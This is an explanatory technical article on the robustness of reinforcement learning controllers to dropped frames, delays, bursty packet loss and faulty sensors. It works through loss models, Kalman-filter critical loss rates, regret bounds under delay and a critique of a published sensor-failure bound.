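# Robustness of reinforcement learning controllers to lost communication and faulty sensors in remote control

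## How lost and faulty readings upset a learned controller

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions on a machine or a simulation of one, receives a numerical score after each action, and adjusts its rule for choosing actions until the total score is high. The finished rule often runs on a computer some distance from the machine, such as a ground station that steers a drone or a server that drives a factory arm. The sensor readings then have to cross a network, which loses some and delays others, and the sensors themselves sometimes break.

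A controller trained on perfect readings can perform badly when some are lost. In *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested two standard learned controllers on simulated walking robots while dropping readings at random. Both had been trained with no readings missing, and both scored close to zero once more than about two thirds of the readings were dropped.

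### The control loop

At each time step, usually a small fraction of a second, sensors on the machine take readings such as joint angles, speeds or a camera image, and a link carries them to the controller. The controller's *policy*, the trained function that maps what the controller has observed to its next action, produces a command. Another link carries the command to the actuators (motors, valves, brakes), the machine moves, and the loop repeats. A *frame* is everything the controller should receive at one time step. In some set-ups this includes the *reward*, the score for that step. The *return* is the total reward over one episode, meaning one trial from start to finish. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, and most experiments report their results as returns.

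The mathematical model behind this is the Markov decision process. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes a machine that is in state s at time t when the controller takes an action a. The machine then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and yields a reward. A discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the state and action together contain everything from the past that helps predict what comes next. A controller that receives the true state at every step therefore needs no memory, and many policies have none.

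In *When Sensors Fail*, Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026) trained eight kinds of policy on four simulated robots. The plain network, which used only the current frame, often earned the highest return with complete readings, but its return fell the most on average when sensors failed at random.

When readings go missing, the problem becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process. The controller's observation depends on the state but does not fully determine it, so two situations that call for different actions can produce the same input. In principle, the controller can compensate by using the history, either directly or condensed into a *belief*, a probability distribution over the machine's present state given everything received so far. In a simulated task from *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025), one agent's audio input turned to zeros for half of the steps. A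 model that carried a belief forward succeeded in 85.2% of trials, down from 91.4%, whereas a network without one went off course and did not recover. The health of the sensors is also part of the hidden state because, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out, a real system cannot directly observe whether its sensors are malfunctioning.

### What reaches the policy when something fails

For a learned controller, it makes more sense to sort faults by the readings that arrive than by their cause. A policy receives only numbers, and a loose cable and a crashed device driver may well produce the same ones. People who maintain sensors sort faults by cause, which suits repair work. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for example, separates hardware damage, environmental interference and bad calibration, and has a further class for faults that interact.

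Suppose a joint turns steadily and its true angle at five successive steps is 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 degrees.

| What the policy receives | Input at the five steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing, for two steps | 10, 12, –, –, 18 |
| An old reading (two steps late) | –, –, 10, 12, 14 |
| Readings out of order | 10, 14, 12, 16, 18 |
| A frozen value | 10, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| A zero | 10, 12, 0, 0, 18 |
| A plausible wrong value (3 degrees too high) | 13, 15, 17, 19, 21 |

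Unlike a missing reading, a late one still lets the controller correct its record of the past. The *observation delay* is the number of steps between taking a reading and receiving it. When the delay varies, a newer reading can arrive before an older one, and a controller that acts on the latest arrival then goes back to older information without any sign that it has done so. A time stamp on each reading lets the controller put the readings in order. The time stamp can also be an input to the policy, as in *Chronos Policy* (2026).

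*Frame dropping* is the permanent loss of a whole frame. A neural network expects the same number of inputs at every step, so the controller has to fill the gap. One common choice is *hold-last-value*, which repeats the last reading that arrived. This produces the same numbers as a stuck sensor, but because the controller's own software repeated the reading, it can pass that fact to the policy.

The distinction between faults that come with a sign and faults that do not probably matters more than any row of the table. Reliability engineers make a similar distinction. *Tureis* (2026), on smart-home devices, divides sensor faults into fail-stop faults, where the sensor shuts down, and others, where it keeps producing wrong data. If a fault is *announced*, meaning that it comes with a sign, the designer can add an input that describes it. For single sensors, this can be an *availability mask*,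 a row of ones and zeros that marks which readings are present. For whole frames, it can be the *drop span*, the number of steps since the last frame arrived. *OnDeFog* (Yotsufuji, Nishihara and colleagues, 2026) sets the drop span to 0 when a frame has just arrived and to 2 after two losses in a row. Whether a fault is announced depends partly on the designer. Numbering the frames makes every loss visible, but a driver that repeats old data without flagging it hides the loss again.

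Replacing a lost reading with zero can hide the loss from the controller. Software usually rescales readings before they enter a network by subtracting each sensor's average and dividing by its spread, so a zero looks like an average reading. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues set failed sensors to zero and therefore had to append a mask to distinguish a dead sensor from a healthy one near its average.

Wrong readings that look plausible are the hardest case. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, point out that a channel can be biased, stuck or slightly misaligned in time and still look plausible. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, wrote ten such faults as formulas with adjustable severity. A bias adds a constant to every reading, a drift adds an amount that grows over time, a scaling fault multiplies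 the reading, and a hard fault replaces the signal with a constant. They then corrupted one sensor at a time and measured how well six kinds of trained model could still estimate another quantity, such as heart rate or tyre temperature. Every model had at least one fault setting at which it did no better than always guessing the average. These models were estimators, not controllers, so the study did not directly measure the effect on return. But a policy must also estimate the machine's state, at least implicitly, and there is no obvious reason why faulty readings would affect it less.

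The effect also depends on how much of the frame is lost. When a whole frame is lost, the controller has no current readings and must rely on its memory and its knowledge of how the machine behaves. A *sensor fault* leaves the other sensors working. If a speed sensor dies, the speed can still be calculated from successive position readings, and if it gives a wrong value, those readings will conflict with it. A policy learns to use the other sensors in this way only if its training gives it a reason to. A policy trained on perfect data may rely entirely on the sensor that later fails.

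### Two models of loss

To test or analyse a controller, researchers need a rule for which frames disappear. The simplest is *independent* or *Bernoulli* loss: at every step a biased coin decides, with the same probability p of loss whatever happened before. Hu and colleagues use this model. If d is 1 when the frame at time t drops and 0 when it arrives, the policy's input follows

ŝ(t) = d · ŝ(t−1) + (1 − d) · s(t),

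which is hold-last-value in symbols. The reward gets the same treatment, with one refinement. The machine's side keeps a running total, so the next frame to arrive also brings the rewards from the gap.

The share of missing frames, the *drop rate*, says little by itself about how old the policy's information is. The drop span does, and under independent loss its average is easy to work out. For the span to equal k, the last k frames must all have dropped, which has probability p to the power k, and the frame before them must have arrived, which has probability 1 − p. The mean is therefore the sum over all k of k · pᵏ · (1 − p), which comes to

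mean drop span = p / (1 − p).

At a drop rate of 50%, the policy's latest reading is on average 1 step old. At 80% it is 4 steps old, at 90% it is 9 and at 95% it is 19. A graph of return against drop rate is therefore a little misleading, because the average age rises far more over the last tenth of the axis than over all the rest. At the collapse near 67%, the readings are on average only about 2 steps old. Readings can also be much older than the average. At a 90% drop rate, the newest reading has about a 12% chance of being at least 20 steps old.

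Real links tend to lose frames in runs, for example when a lorry parks in front of the antenna or another network starts transmitting. The usual model for this *burst loss* is the Gilbert–Elliott model, a two-state Markov chain. *Analysis of Stochastic Switched Systems with Application to Networked Control* (2017) describes a channel with a good state, where the probability of loss is small, and a bad state, where it may be large. At each step the channel moves from good to bad with probability α, and from bad to good with probability β. In the simplest version, the Gilbert channel, every frame arrives in the good state and none arrives in the bad state. The long-run drop rate is then α / (α + β). *Layered Constructions for Low-Delay Streaming Codes* (2013) notes that the length of a burst follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/β.

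The mean drop span of a Gilbert channel, calculated in the same way as before, is the drop rate multiplied by the mean burst length. At a drop rate of 10%, independent losses give a mean burst of 1.1 steps and a mean drop span of 0.11. If the losses come in bursts that average 10 steps, the controller receives every reading most of the time, then receives none for about ten steps. The drop rate is still 10%, but the mean drop span is 1, nine times as long.

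*The Burst Failure Influence on the H∞ Norm* (2018) notes that the designer of a networked controller usually knows only the loss rate. According to *From Gaussian Fading to Gilbert-Elliott* (2026), people who do use the two-state model often choose its parameters to suit a scenario or fit them to data. That paper instead derives them from a physical description of the radio channel. The choice of loss model affects which remedies appear to work. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) tested simulated robots that send messages redundantly to guard against loss. At an 80% loss rate, the robots completed 21.9% of their waypoints when losses were independent and 17.5% when losses came in bursts, because a burst tends to drop both copies of a message.

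A two-state chain produces bursts only when a loss makes the next loss more likely, which for the Gilbert channel requires α + β to be below 1. The sensor model of Vogt-Lowell and colleagues gives each sensor its own two-state chain and each group of sensors another, for shared parts such as a power line. A sensor works only when both chains are up. The design is sensible and can represent long outages, but in the experiments a working group fails with probability 55% per step and a failed one recovers with probability 90%. A group that is down is therefore less likely to be down at the next step (10%) than a group that is up (55%). Each sensor is available about 61% of the time. The paper presents its failures as persistent, but with these settings group outages last barely more than one step on average.

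### A worked example

A machine with a single number for its state is enough to show how the damage arises. Let x be the distance from where the machine should be, and let it change by

x′ = 1.2x + u,

where u is the command. Left alone, the machine drifts away, and its error grows by a fifth at each step. The policy is u = −1.2 times the last reading. With perfect readings this is as good as a controller can be: from any starting point, x is 0 after one step and remains there.

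The system starts at x = 1. The reading arrives, the policy commands −1.2, and x becomes 0. The link then fails, and the software holds the last reading, which is 1. The policy commands −1.2 again, although the right command is now zero, and x becomes −1.2. At the next step, the machine multiplies that error by 1.2 and the policy subtracts another 1.2, so x becomes −2.64. After the third missing reading x is −4.37, and after the fourth it is −6.44.

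The command −1.2 was correct for the state one step earlier, so the fault lies in the stale input and not in the policy's formula, which hasn't changed. In a control loop, the mistaken command moves the machine, and the next mistake starts from there. This doesn't happen in the forecasting tests of Windmann and colleagues, which deliberately leave out closed-loop effects and compare each forecast with the same future whatever the model predicts. A forecaster that reads 1 instead of 0 four times makes the same mistake four times. How far the errors grow in a control loop depends on the machine. If the factor were 0.8 instead of 1.2 in both the machine and the policy, the held reading would still push x away from 0, but never beyond −4. For a machine that runs away by itself, the loss rates it can tolerate can be worked out exactly.

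Lost readings can also push the machine into states the policy never met in training. Suppose training always started with x between −1 and 1 and used perfect readings. The policy then never met a state outside that range or needed a command larger than 1.2. A linear formula such as −1.2x works just as well at −6.44, but a neural network is not guaranteed to, because training put no constraint on its output there. Even the ideal formula fails at −6.44 if the motor cannot deliver more than 1.2, because the machine's own drift then exceeds the motor's full strength, even with perfect readings. One lost frame earlier, at −4.37, the same motor could still bring the machine slowly back once readings resumed. *RoboDreamer* (2026) similarly describes humanoid robot policies that do well under clean sensing but become brittle when dropouts, delays or lost packets interrupt the stream.

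A controller that predicts does much better here. From the last reading, x = 1, and its own command, −1.2, it calculates that x is now 0, so it commands 0 and the machine stays put. Filling the gap with a zero gives the same result here, but whether zero is the better filler depends on the situation. If a steady push of +1 is added at every step, from wind for instance, then x′ = 1.2x + u + 1, and with perfect readings the policy keeps the machine steady at x = 1, a little off target. The table gives x at the five steps after the last reading.

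| Stand-in for the missing reading | No push | Steady push of +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Last reading, held | 0, −1.20, −2.64, −4.37, −6.44 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Zero | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2.20, 3.64, 5.37, 7.44 |
| Prediction that leaves out the push | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2.20, 3.64, 5.37, 7.44 |
| Prediction that includes the push | (no push to include) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Replacing a lost reading with the last value received works when the state has settled, but not when it has just changed. Replacing it with zero works when the machine is near its target. Experiments that compare these methods on simulated robots therefore depend on the robot's state when readings are lost. Prediction can work in all these cases, but it is only as good as its model of the machine, and if the machine is unstable, the error from even a small omission grows. For example, a disturbance of 0.1 just after the last reading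 grows to 0.52 after nine steps without readings, and the controller cannot detect it by calculating from past commands.

Some controllers plan several commands ahead, so they already have commands to follow when a reading is lost. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) compares robot policies that hold position when an observation is missing with one that continues with its planned actions. In the example without the push, a plan made at the start would be −1.2, 0, 0, 0, and following it without further readings would be exactly right.

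### When commands go missing

In the cases so far, every command has reached the motor. Hu and colleagues assume this throughout, reasoning that the controlled agent carries out its own actions. That assumption is hard to defend if the policy runs remotely and sends its commands over a network.

When a command is lost rather than a reading, the controller still has a correct view of the machine and can correct the error as soon as a command gets through. In the example without the push, suppose the command at x = 1 is lost and the motor does nothing. Then x rises to 1.2, the next reading shows this, and the policy sends −1.44, which brings x to 0. The controller that predicts from its own commands has more trouble if readings are missing as well, because unless the machine acknowledges each command, the prediction includes the effect of one that never arrived. For delay, the direction matters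 less. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues delayed either observations or actions by up to 20 steps and found that the two did similar harm.

The motor also needs a substitute when no command arrives. It can apply zero, repeat the previous command, or apply an estimate of what the controller would have sent. *An analytical framework for analysis and design of networked control systems* (2015) covers all three schemes. *Optimal Control for Discrete-time NCSs with Input Delay and Markovian Packet Losses* (2020) holds that repeating the previous command is better than applying zero in most cases, while *Formation Control in Multi-Agent Systems Over Packet Dropping Links* (2015) cites earlier findings that neither is better in general.

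In *Optimal control over Markovian wireless communication channels under generalized packet dropout compensation*, Zacchia Lun, Smarra and D'Innocenzo (2025) had the motor respond to a lost command by applying the previous one multiplied by a factor between 0 (zero) and 1 (repeat). They calculated the effect on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright, over a wireless link that loses about 9% of commands in bursts. The controller was designed with classical control theory, not learned, and it received every reading intact. Applying zero gave the lowest long-run cost, 0.0005, against 0.52 for repeating. However, a factor of 0.92, close to full repetition, damped disturbances fastest, so even on one machine the best factor depends on whether the designer wants low long-run cost or fast damping.

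A controller designed for the same loss rate, but on the assumption that losses are independent, is unstable on the bursty link, in the sense that the expected squared error grows without limit. This instability was hard to see in simulation. In a million one-minute runs, this controller had the lowest average cost of the three designs compared when the 0.05% of runs with a burst of 16 lost commands were excluded. With those runs included, its average cost was higher than that of the controller designed for bursts.

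## What mathematics proves about control with missing readings

Exact limits are known for linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed multiple of the current one plus the command and a random disturbance. An engineer who knows how fast such a system drifts away without control can calculate what share of readings can be lost before no controller, learned or not, can keep it stable. Only bounds are known for the decision processes used in reinforcement learning, and these are mostly too loose to make useful predictions about neural networks controlling real robots.

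### The critical loss rate

The Kalman filter is the standard method for estimating the state of a linear machine from noisy readings. It keeps an estimate and the variance of its error, which is the average squared error. At each step it predicts the next state from the machine's equation, then corrects the prediction with the new reading. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004), each reading arrives with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and the filter skips the correction when none arrives. This filter is the best possible estimator for a linear machine with Gaussian noise, provided it has a record of which readings arrived.

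Take a machine with a single number for its state, which multiplies its distance from the target by a at every step. Let V be the error variance of the predicted state, w the variance of the disturbance at each step, and r the variance of the sensor's noise. Then

V′ = a²V + w when no reading arrives,

V′ = a² · Vr / (V + r) + w when one does.

The fraction Vr / (V + r) is never larger than r. A single reading therefore brings the variance back to a²r + w or less, however large it had grown, so what matters is the length of the gaps. Each lost reading multiplies the variance by a², and k losses in a row multiply it by a to the power 2k. If the link loses each reading with probability p, the chance of k losses in a row is p to the power k. The average therefore contains terms of the size (a²p)ᵏ, whose sum over all k is finite only if a²p is below 1. The mean squared error stays bounded only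 if

p < 1/a².

For a = 1.2, the critical loss rate is 1/1.44, or about 69%. Sinopoli and colleagues used a = −1.25, for which the critical rate is 64%, and simulated the machine at loss rates of 60% and 70%. The estimation error was dramatically larger at 70%. (Hu and colleagues' walking robots failed at about two thirds, but the resemblance to 69% is a coincidence, since 1.2 is an arbitrary choice.)

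The limit applies to every controller, because commands do not reduce uncertainty about the machine's state. The controller knows its own commands, so they shift the true state and the estimate by the same amount and leave the error unchanged. The machine's mean squared distance from the target can't be smaller than the mean squared error of the best estimate. At a loss rate of 70%, even a neural network with unlimited memory could not keep the a = 1.2 machine's mean squared distance bounded. Below 69%, a simple controller can keep it bounded by estimating the state and commanding −1.2 times the estimate.

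A controller that only holds the last reading fails at a much lower loss rate. If it commands −1.2 times the held reading, each gap multiplies the error, apart from disturbances, by a factor that grows with the length of the gap. The error stays bounded if the average square of this factor is less than 1, which is true only up to a loss rate of about 24.5%. A gentler policy that commands −0.6 times the held reading tolerates about 48%, but it takes longer to remove an error when every reading arrives. Training with lost frames could therefore help even a policy without memory, by teaching it to react less strongly.

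A machine with several state variables has several growth factors, the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes it. Sinopoli and colleagues proved that such a machine also has a critical loss rate, which is at most 1/a², where a is now the largest growth factor. They could compute the rate exactly only in special cases, such as when a single frame determines the whole state or when only one variable is unstable. In *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Mo and Sinopoli (2010) showed that the critical rate equals 1/a² for most other machines as well.

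The exceptions can tolerate far less loss. In one of their examples, two state variables double in size at each step, the second also changes sign, and a single sensor measures only the sum of the two. Readings an even number of steps apart give the same combination of the variables, so the later reading adds almost nothing. The filter needs one reading from an even step and one from an odd step. According to their formula, this system tolerates a loss rate of only 1/16, about 6%, instead of 1/4. This is easy to fix if the designer controls the sensor's clock. Park and Sahai, in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, proved that taking the readings at slightly random times restores the tolerable loss rate to 1/a².

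A machine may not fail as soon as the loss rate passes the critical value. In a later paper, also titled *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009) proved that the error variance settles into a stable pattern of ups and downs at any arrival rate above zero, although above the critical loss rate that pattern may have no finite mean. With a = 1.2, a disturbance variance of 1, a perfect sensor and a loss rate of 80%, rare long gaps between readings make the mean infinite. Yet 59% of the time the newest reading is at most three steps old, and the error variance is then at most 4.5. An average over simulated runs can therefore look acceptable until a long gap occurs, as with Zacchia Lun and colleagues' pendulum.

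### The limit for bursts

When losses come in bursts, the limit depends on the chance that one loss follows another. Huang and Dey (2007), in *Stability of Kalman filtering with Markovian packet losses*, studied the filter on a Gilbert channel. They followed the error variance at the end of each gap, where it peaks in a machine with one state variable. With β as the probability that the channel recovers at the next step, the average peak stays bounded if and only if

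a²(1 − β) < 1.

The reasoning is the same as for independent losses. Once a burst has begun, each further loss has probability 1 − β and multiplies the variance by a². The condition does not depend on the probability that a burst begins. For a = 1.2, the chance that another loss follows a loss must be below 69%, so bursts must average less than 3.3 steps. Independent loss is the special case in which a loss is equally likely after a loss or an arrival.

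For a perfect sensor and a disturbance variance of 1, the long-run mean squared error works out to

drop rate / (1 − a²(1 − β)).

The table applies this formula to the a = 1.2 machine.

| Losses | Drop rate | Mean burst (steps) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1.1 | 0.12 |
| Independent | 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| Independent | 65% | 2.9 | 10 |
| Independent | 70% | 3.3 | unbounded |
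| In bursts | 10% | 2 | 0.36 |
| In bursts | 10% | 3 | 2.5 |
| In bursts | 10% | 4 | unbounded |

A link that loses one reading in ten can thus be worse than a link that loses two in three. Reducing the drop rate from 10% to 1% leaves the mean squared error infinite if bursts of losses still average four steps. A link can also lose more than 69% of its readings and still have a finite mean squared error. For example, a link that fails after almost every arrival but recovers with probability 35% at each step loses about 74% of its readings, and its error stays finite.

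Huang and Dey's condition also suffices for larger machines if one frame determines the whole state. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels*, describe it as necessary and sufficient for these machines. They also proved that, apart from some borderline machines, a bounded average error at the peaks implies a bounded average error at every step. If the filter needs several frames to determine the state, the chance that a burst begins can also matter, because a new burst may start before enough frames have arrived. Wu and colleagues proved that a critical curve separates safe combinations of failure and recovery rates from unsafe ones, but there is no general formula for the curve.

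Published guarantees can greatly understate how much loss such machines tolerate. One two-variable example has growth factors of 1.2 and 1.3 and a channel that recovers with probability 65%. Huang and Dey's original condition guaranteed stability only up to a long-run loss rate of 5.8%. A simple formula from Wu and colleagues raised this to 25.3%, and their most precise test put no limit on the failure rate, which corresponds to a loss rate of about 61%. The machine and channel are the same in all three calculations, so a low guaranteed rate may reflect a weak proof rather than a fragile machine.

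Both limits depend on the length of the time step. Suppose an error doubles every half second. At 10 readings per second, a is about 1.15 and the critical independent loss rate is 76%. At 50 readings per second, a is about 1.03 and the critical rate is 95%. The limit on bursts hardly changes when measured in seconds, since their average length must stay below about 0.41 seconds at 10 readings per second and 0.37 seconds at 50. Sampling faster is therefore a good defence against scattered losses but not against bursts, such as those caused by a lorry blocking the antenna.

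### From linear machines to real robots

No single growth factor describes a walking robot, because its errors grow quickly at some points in the stride and shrink at others. Once the robot has fallen, how fast they grow no longer matters. A machine that settles by itself, with a growth factor a below 1, has no critical rate, because its mean squared error stays finite even if every reading is lost.

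For a machine that does run away, the critical loss rate is likely to be too high, because it assumes a motor of unlimited strength. If the motor of the a = 1.2 machine can deliver at most 1.2, it cannot bring the machine back from a distance of more than 6. At a loss rate of 50%, well below the critical 69%, an episode of 1,000 steps has about a 38% chance of containing a gap of ten or more steps. After ten steps without readings, the typical error is about 9 if the disturbance variance is 1. The machine will be lost before long, even though the mean squared error of the estimate is finite at this loss rate.

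For a real robot, it is probably more useful to ask how often a gap in the readings lasts so long that the robot reaches a state it can't recover from. The theory gives part of the answer by describing how the error grows during a gap. But which states the robot can recover from depends on its motors and its trained policy, and if the policy is a deep network, there is usually no formula for them.

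The Kalman filter also uses the machine's exact equation, whereas a learned policy must learn to predict from data. The linear results don't cover how much data that takes.

### The augmented state

Reinforcement learning theory usually works with a finite number of states and actions. It handles late and missing readings with the *augmented state*, which consists of the last state received and all the actions taken since. Under the Markov assumption, the controller can calculate the probability of each possible present state from the augmented state, and older history adds no information. This turns a problem with hidden information into an ordinary decision process, whose best policy needs no memory beyond the augmented state.

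The number of augmented states grows exponentially with the delay. With S states, A actions and a constant delay of d steps, there are S · Aᵈ of them. For the 20 states and 5 actions that Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023) used in the simulations for *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, a delay of one step gives 100 augmented states, four steps give 12,500, and ten give about 195 million. If readings are lost at random, a gap can last as long as the episode, so the augmented states must include action sequences of every length up to that. For random delays, Chen and colleagues also include the number of steps since the last arrival, because the time already waited affects the chance that a reading arrives next.

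A neural network doesn't store a separate entry for every augmented state. For a robot with six motors, each step of delay adds only six numbers to the network's input. The difficulty is instead in learning the function, since the network must in effect simulate the machine over the whole gap before choosing an action.

### How much harder learning becomes

Chen and colleagues measure how much return the learner loses while it is learning, which is called *regret*. For each episode, they subtract the expected return of the learner's current policy from that of the best policy that has to work with the same late or missing readings. Regret is the sum of these differences over all K episodes. If regret grows in proportion to √K, the average shortfall per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so the learner's average expected return approaches that of the best policy.

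Chen and colleagues' algorithm estimates only how the machine moves in one step and how long readings take to arrive, then builds the whole augmented process from these estimates. It therefore needs less data than a naive learner, which would treat every augmented state as new and need data in proportion to the number of states. When planning, the algorithm gives rarely tried actions higher values than it estimates from the data, which makes it explore them.

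For delayed readings, and with logarithmic factors and a smaller term left out, the regret is at most a constant times

D^(5/2) · √(H³SAK).

H is the number of steps in an episode, and D is the longest delay plus one, capped at H. Without delay, D is 1 and the expression reduces to the known result for ordinary decision processes. The expression does not contain the factor Aᵈ, so the amount of data needed does not grow exponentially with the delay, even though the number of augmented states does.

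How much a delay slows learning is much less certain. A maximum delay of four steps makes D equal to 5 and multiplies the upper bound by 56. The learner would then need 3,125 times as many episodes for the leading term to guarantee the same average shortfall as without delay. Chen and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which no algorithm can beat on every problem. It grows only with √D, so matching the average shortfall without delay would take five times as many episodes under this bound. They suspect that the lower bound can be raised.

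The delay theorem assumes that readings arrive in order, with at most one new reading at each step, and that the learner receives all outstanding readings after the episode ends. The learner therefore sees every transition eventually, but too late to act on it. This is reasonable for offline analysis of a logged trial, provided the machine kept its own record.

Permanent losses also remove training data. The learner needs two consecutive frames to see how the machine moves in one step. If each frame arrives with probability λ, both arrive with probability λ², so Chen and colleagues' general bound for missing readings has a factor of about 1/λ² when few frames arrive. This factor is 4 at a drop rate of 50% and 100 at 90%. The bound is also proportional to S instead of √S.

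Chen and colleagues obtained the better dependence on S only for drop rates p below 1/A, where A is the number of actions. With five actions, the drop rate has to be below 20%. The condition resembles the critical loss rate of a linear machine. A run of m losses has a probability of about p to the power m, but it allows A to the power m different action sequences, and the learner may have to try them all. If pA is below 1, the probability of a run shrinks faster than the number of sequences grows, so long runs contribute little, just as the error variance stays finite if pa² is below 1. A linear machine becomes uncontrollable in mean square above its critical loss rate, whereas above 1/A only the proof stops working. They conjecture that the best learning strategy does change at 1/A, but leave the question open.

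Even within the limit, the better rate can take a very long time to appear. With 20 states, five actions and a 4% drop rate, a second term in the bound dominates for about the first 64 million episodes, not counting the effect of episode length.

Chen and colleagues make two assumptions that matter for remote control. The first is that each frame is lost independently of the others, which excludes bursts of losses. The second is that the learner is told of each loss, which excludes unannounced faults. If the learner mistakes a repeated frame for a new one, it records a transition that never happened, which makes its estimate of the machine wrong rather than just slow to improve.

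"Efficient" in the paper's title refers to the amount of data, not computing time. Chen and colleagues cite a result from Walsh and co-workers (2007) that finding the best policy under a constant delay is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential computing time in the worst case. Some cases are easier, such as machines whose behaviour is nearly deterministic. The algorithm from Chen and colleagues plans over the full set of augmented states.

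The learning bounds give little numerical guidance for deep networks. A robot with ten sensors, each with readings divided into ten bands, has ten billion states, so √S alone is 100,000. With continuous commands, the number of actions is infinite and the condition on the drop rate can't be met. Networks can learn with far less data because they treat similar states alike, but these theorems don't account for that. The algorithm's basic approach, learning the machine's one-step behaviour and using it to fill in missing readings, probably does carry over to deep networks.

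### How much return a delay costs the best policy

Regret compares a controller with the best policy that receives the same late readings, so a controller can have low regret and still perform poorly if that best policy is poor. Chen and colleagues therefore also bound the difference between the best return with delay and the best return without it.

The bound has two parts at each step. One comes from having to choose a single action for all the states the machine might be in. Suppose two states are equally likely, and each gives a reward of 1 for a different action. A controller that has to guess the state then gets 0.5 on average, compared with 1 for a controller that knows it. The other part arises because a controller with late readings steers the machine into different states from then on. Delay reduces the return only when there is uncertainty about what the machine did in the meantime.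 If the machine is fully deterministic, both parts are zero, because the controller can calculate the present state from the old reading and its own actions.

The loss can jump abruptly as the delay increases. For any delay d, Chen and colleagues construct a process in which a delay of d steps does not reduce the achievable return, but one more step halves it. The machine begins in one of two states at random and stays there. The controller can earn a reward only at a single later step, by choosing the right action for that state. With a delay of d, the first reading arrives just in time for that choice, so with a delay of d + 1 the controller has to guess.

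This example is artificial, but real tasks have similar moments, such as when a gripper has to close. Good performance at a delay of three steps does not show that a robot is safe at four. The decline may well be gradual on a particular machine. The theorem only rules out a general curve of return against delay that holds for every task.

### A bound on return lost to sensor failures

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues consider a different case, in which some sensors fail while others keep working, and the states and actions may be continuous. Their theorem covers a fixed policy that acts only on the current frame, with zeros in place of the failed sensors' readings. At each step, they compare the action the policy chooses from the incomplete frame with the one it would have chosen from the complete frame. They then calculate how much this difference changes the later return, assuming the policy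 has complete frames from then on. The total loss is the sum of the absolute values of these changes, with later steps discounted by γ.

The bound consists of an average loss and an allowance for bad luck. The average loss is at most

L_Q · L_π / (1 − γ) × the sum over all sensors of (downtime × average size of the reading).

The policy's sensitivity, L_π, is the most its action can change when a reading changes by one unit. L_Q is the most the later return can change when the action changes by one unit. Their product is the most return that can be lost at one step per unit of error caused by a missing reading. Dividing by 1 − γ sums these losses over all steps, with discounting.

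The allowance for bad luck is

C × the smaller of √(2τ ln(2/δ) / (1 − γ²)) + (4/3) τ ln(2/δ) and 1 / (1 − γ).

C is the worst possible loss at a single step, which is L_Q · L_π times the sum of the largest values the sensors can report. The *mixing time* τ is roughly the number of steps until the starting state of the machine and its sensors no longer affects their current state, so it is long when outages are long. The user of the bound chooses δ, the accepted probability that the loss exceeds the bound.

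To illustrate the size of the terms, suppose the machine has ten sensors and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the discounted return is at most 100 when γ = 0.99. The failure rates come from Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' experiments, and the other values are deliberately mild.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Policy sensitivity L_π | 0.1 |
| Return sensitivity L_Q | 1 |
| Downtime of each sensor | 38.6% |
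| Average and largest size of a reading | 0.8 and 3 |
| Mixing time τ, from the failure rates alone | 1.5 steps |
| Accepted probability δ | 5% |
| **Bound on the average loss** | **31** |
| **Allowance for bad luck** | **94** |

The total is 125, more than the whole return. In this case, the theorem guarantees nothing that wasn't already certain.

More reliable sensors would barely reduce the larger term, the allowance for bad luck. If the sensor groups failed with probability 1% per step instead of 55%, the downtime would fall to about 2% and the bound on the average loss to 1.7. The allowance would remain at 94 because it depends on the worst possible step, not on how often sensors fail. In this case, a much simpler argument gives a tighter bound of 35, because a quantity that is never negative exceeds twenty times its average at most 5% of the time.

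The mixing time in the table is also too short. The theorem defines it for the machine and the sensors together, but Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' formula estimates it from only the failure and recovery rates. A walking robot's posture almost certainly depends on its starting posture for more than one or two control steps. In this example, once τ exceeds about nine steps, the second expression in the allowance becomes the smaller one, and the allowance equals the worst possible loss at every step.

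### Failures that change the machine's state

The bound on the average loss requires that a sensor's status, working or failed, be independent of the machine's state at that moment. A failure that lasts more than a few steps breaks this independence, even if its cause is unrelated to the state, as with a loose cable in a machine that hardly vibrates. While the sensor is down, the policy chooses different actions, and after a few steps these actions have brought the machine to a different state than it would have reached with the sensor working.

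The a = 1.2 machine shows how large the error from assuming independence can be. In this example, the disturbance variance is 1, the link loses 10% of readings in bursts that average three steps, and the controller replaces missing readings with zero. The mean squared distance from the target is then 2.3 at steps when the reading arrives and 25 at steps when it does not. If the distance were independent of whether the reading arrives, both values would equal the overall average of 4.6. The assumption understates the damage because readings tend to be largest when they are lost.

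There are two ways to interpret the theorem, and each has a problem. If the sum uses the states that the machine visits with failing sensors, the signed sum equals the lost return on average, by a standard identity. But those states depend on past failures, so independence does not hold when failures persist. If the sum uses the states that the machine would visit with all sensors working, independence can hold, but the sum leaves out the drift that the failures cause. Both problems disappear if each step's failures are independent of earlier ones, but the theorem is meant to cover persistent failures.

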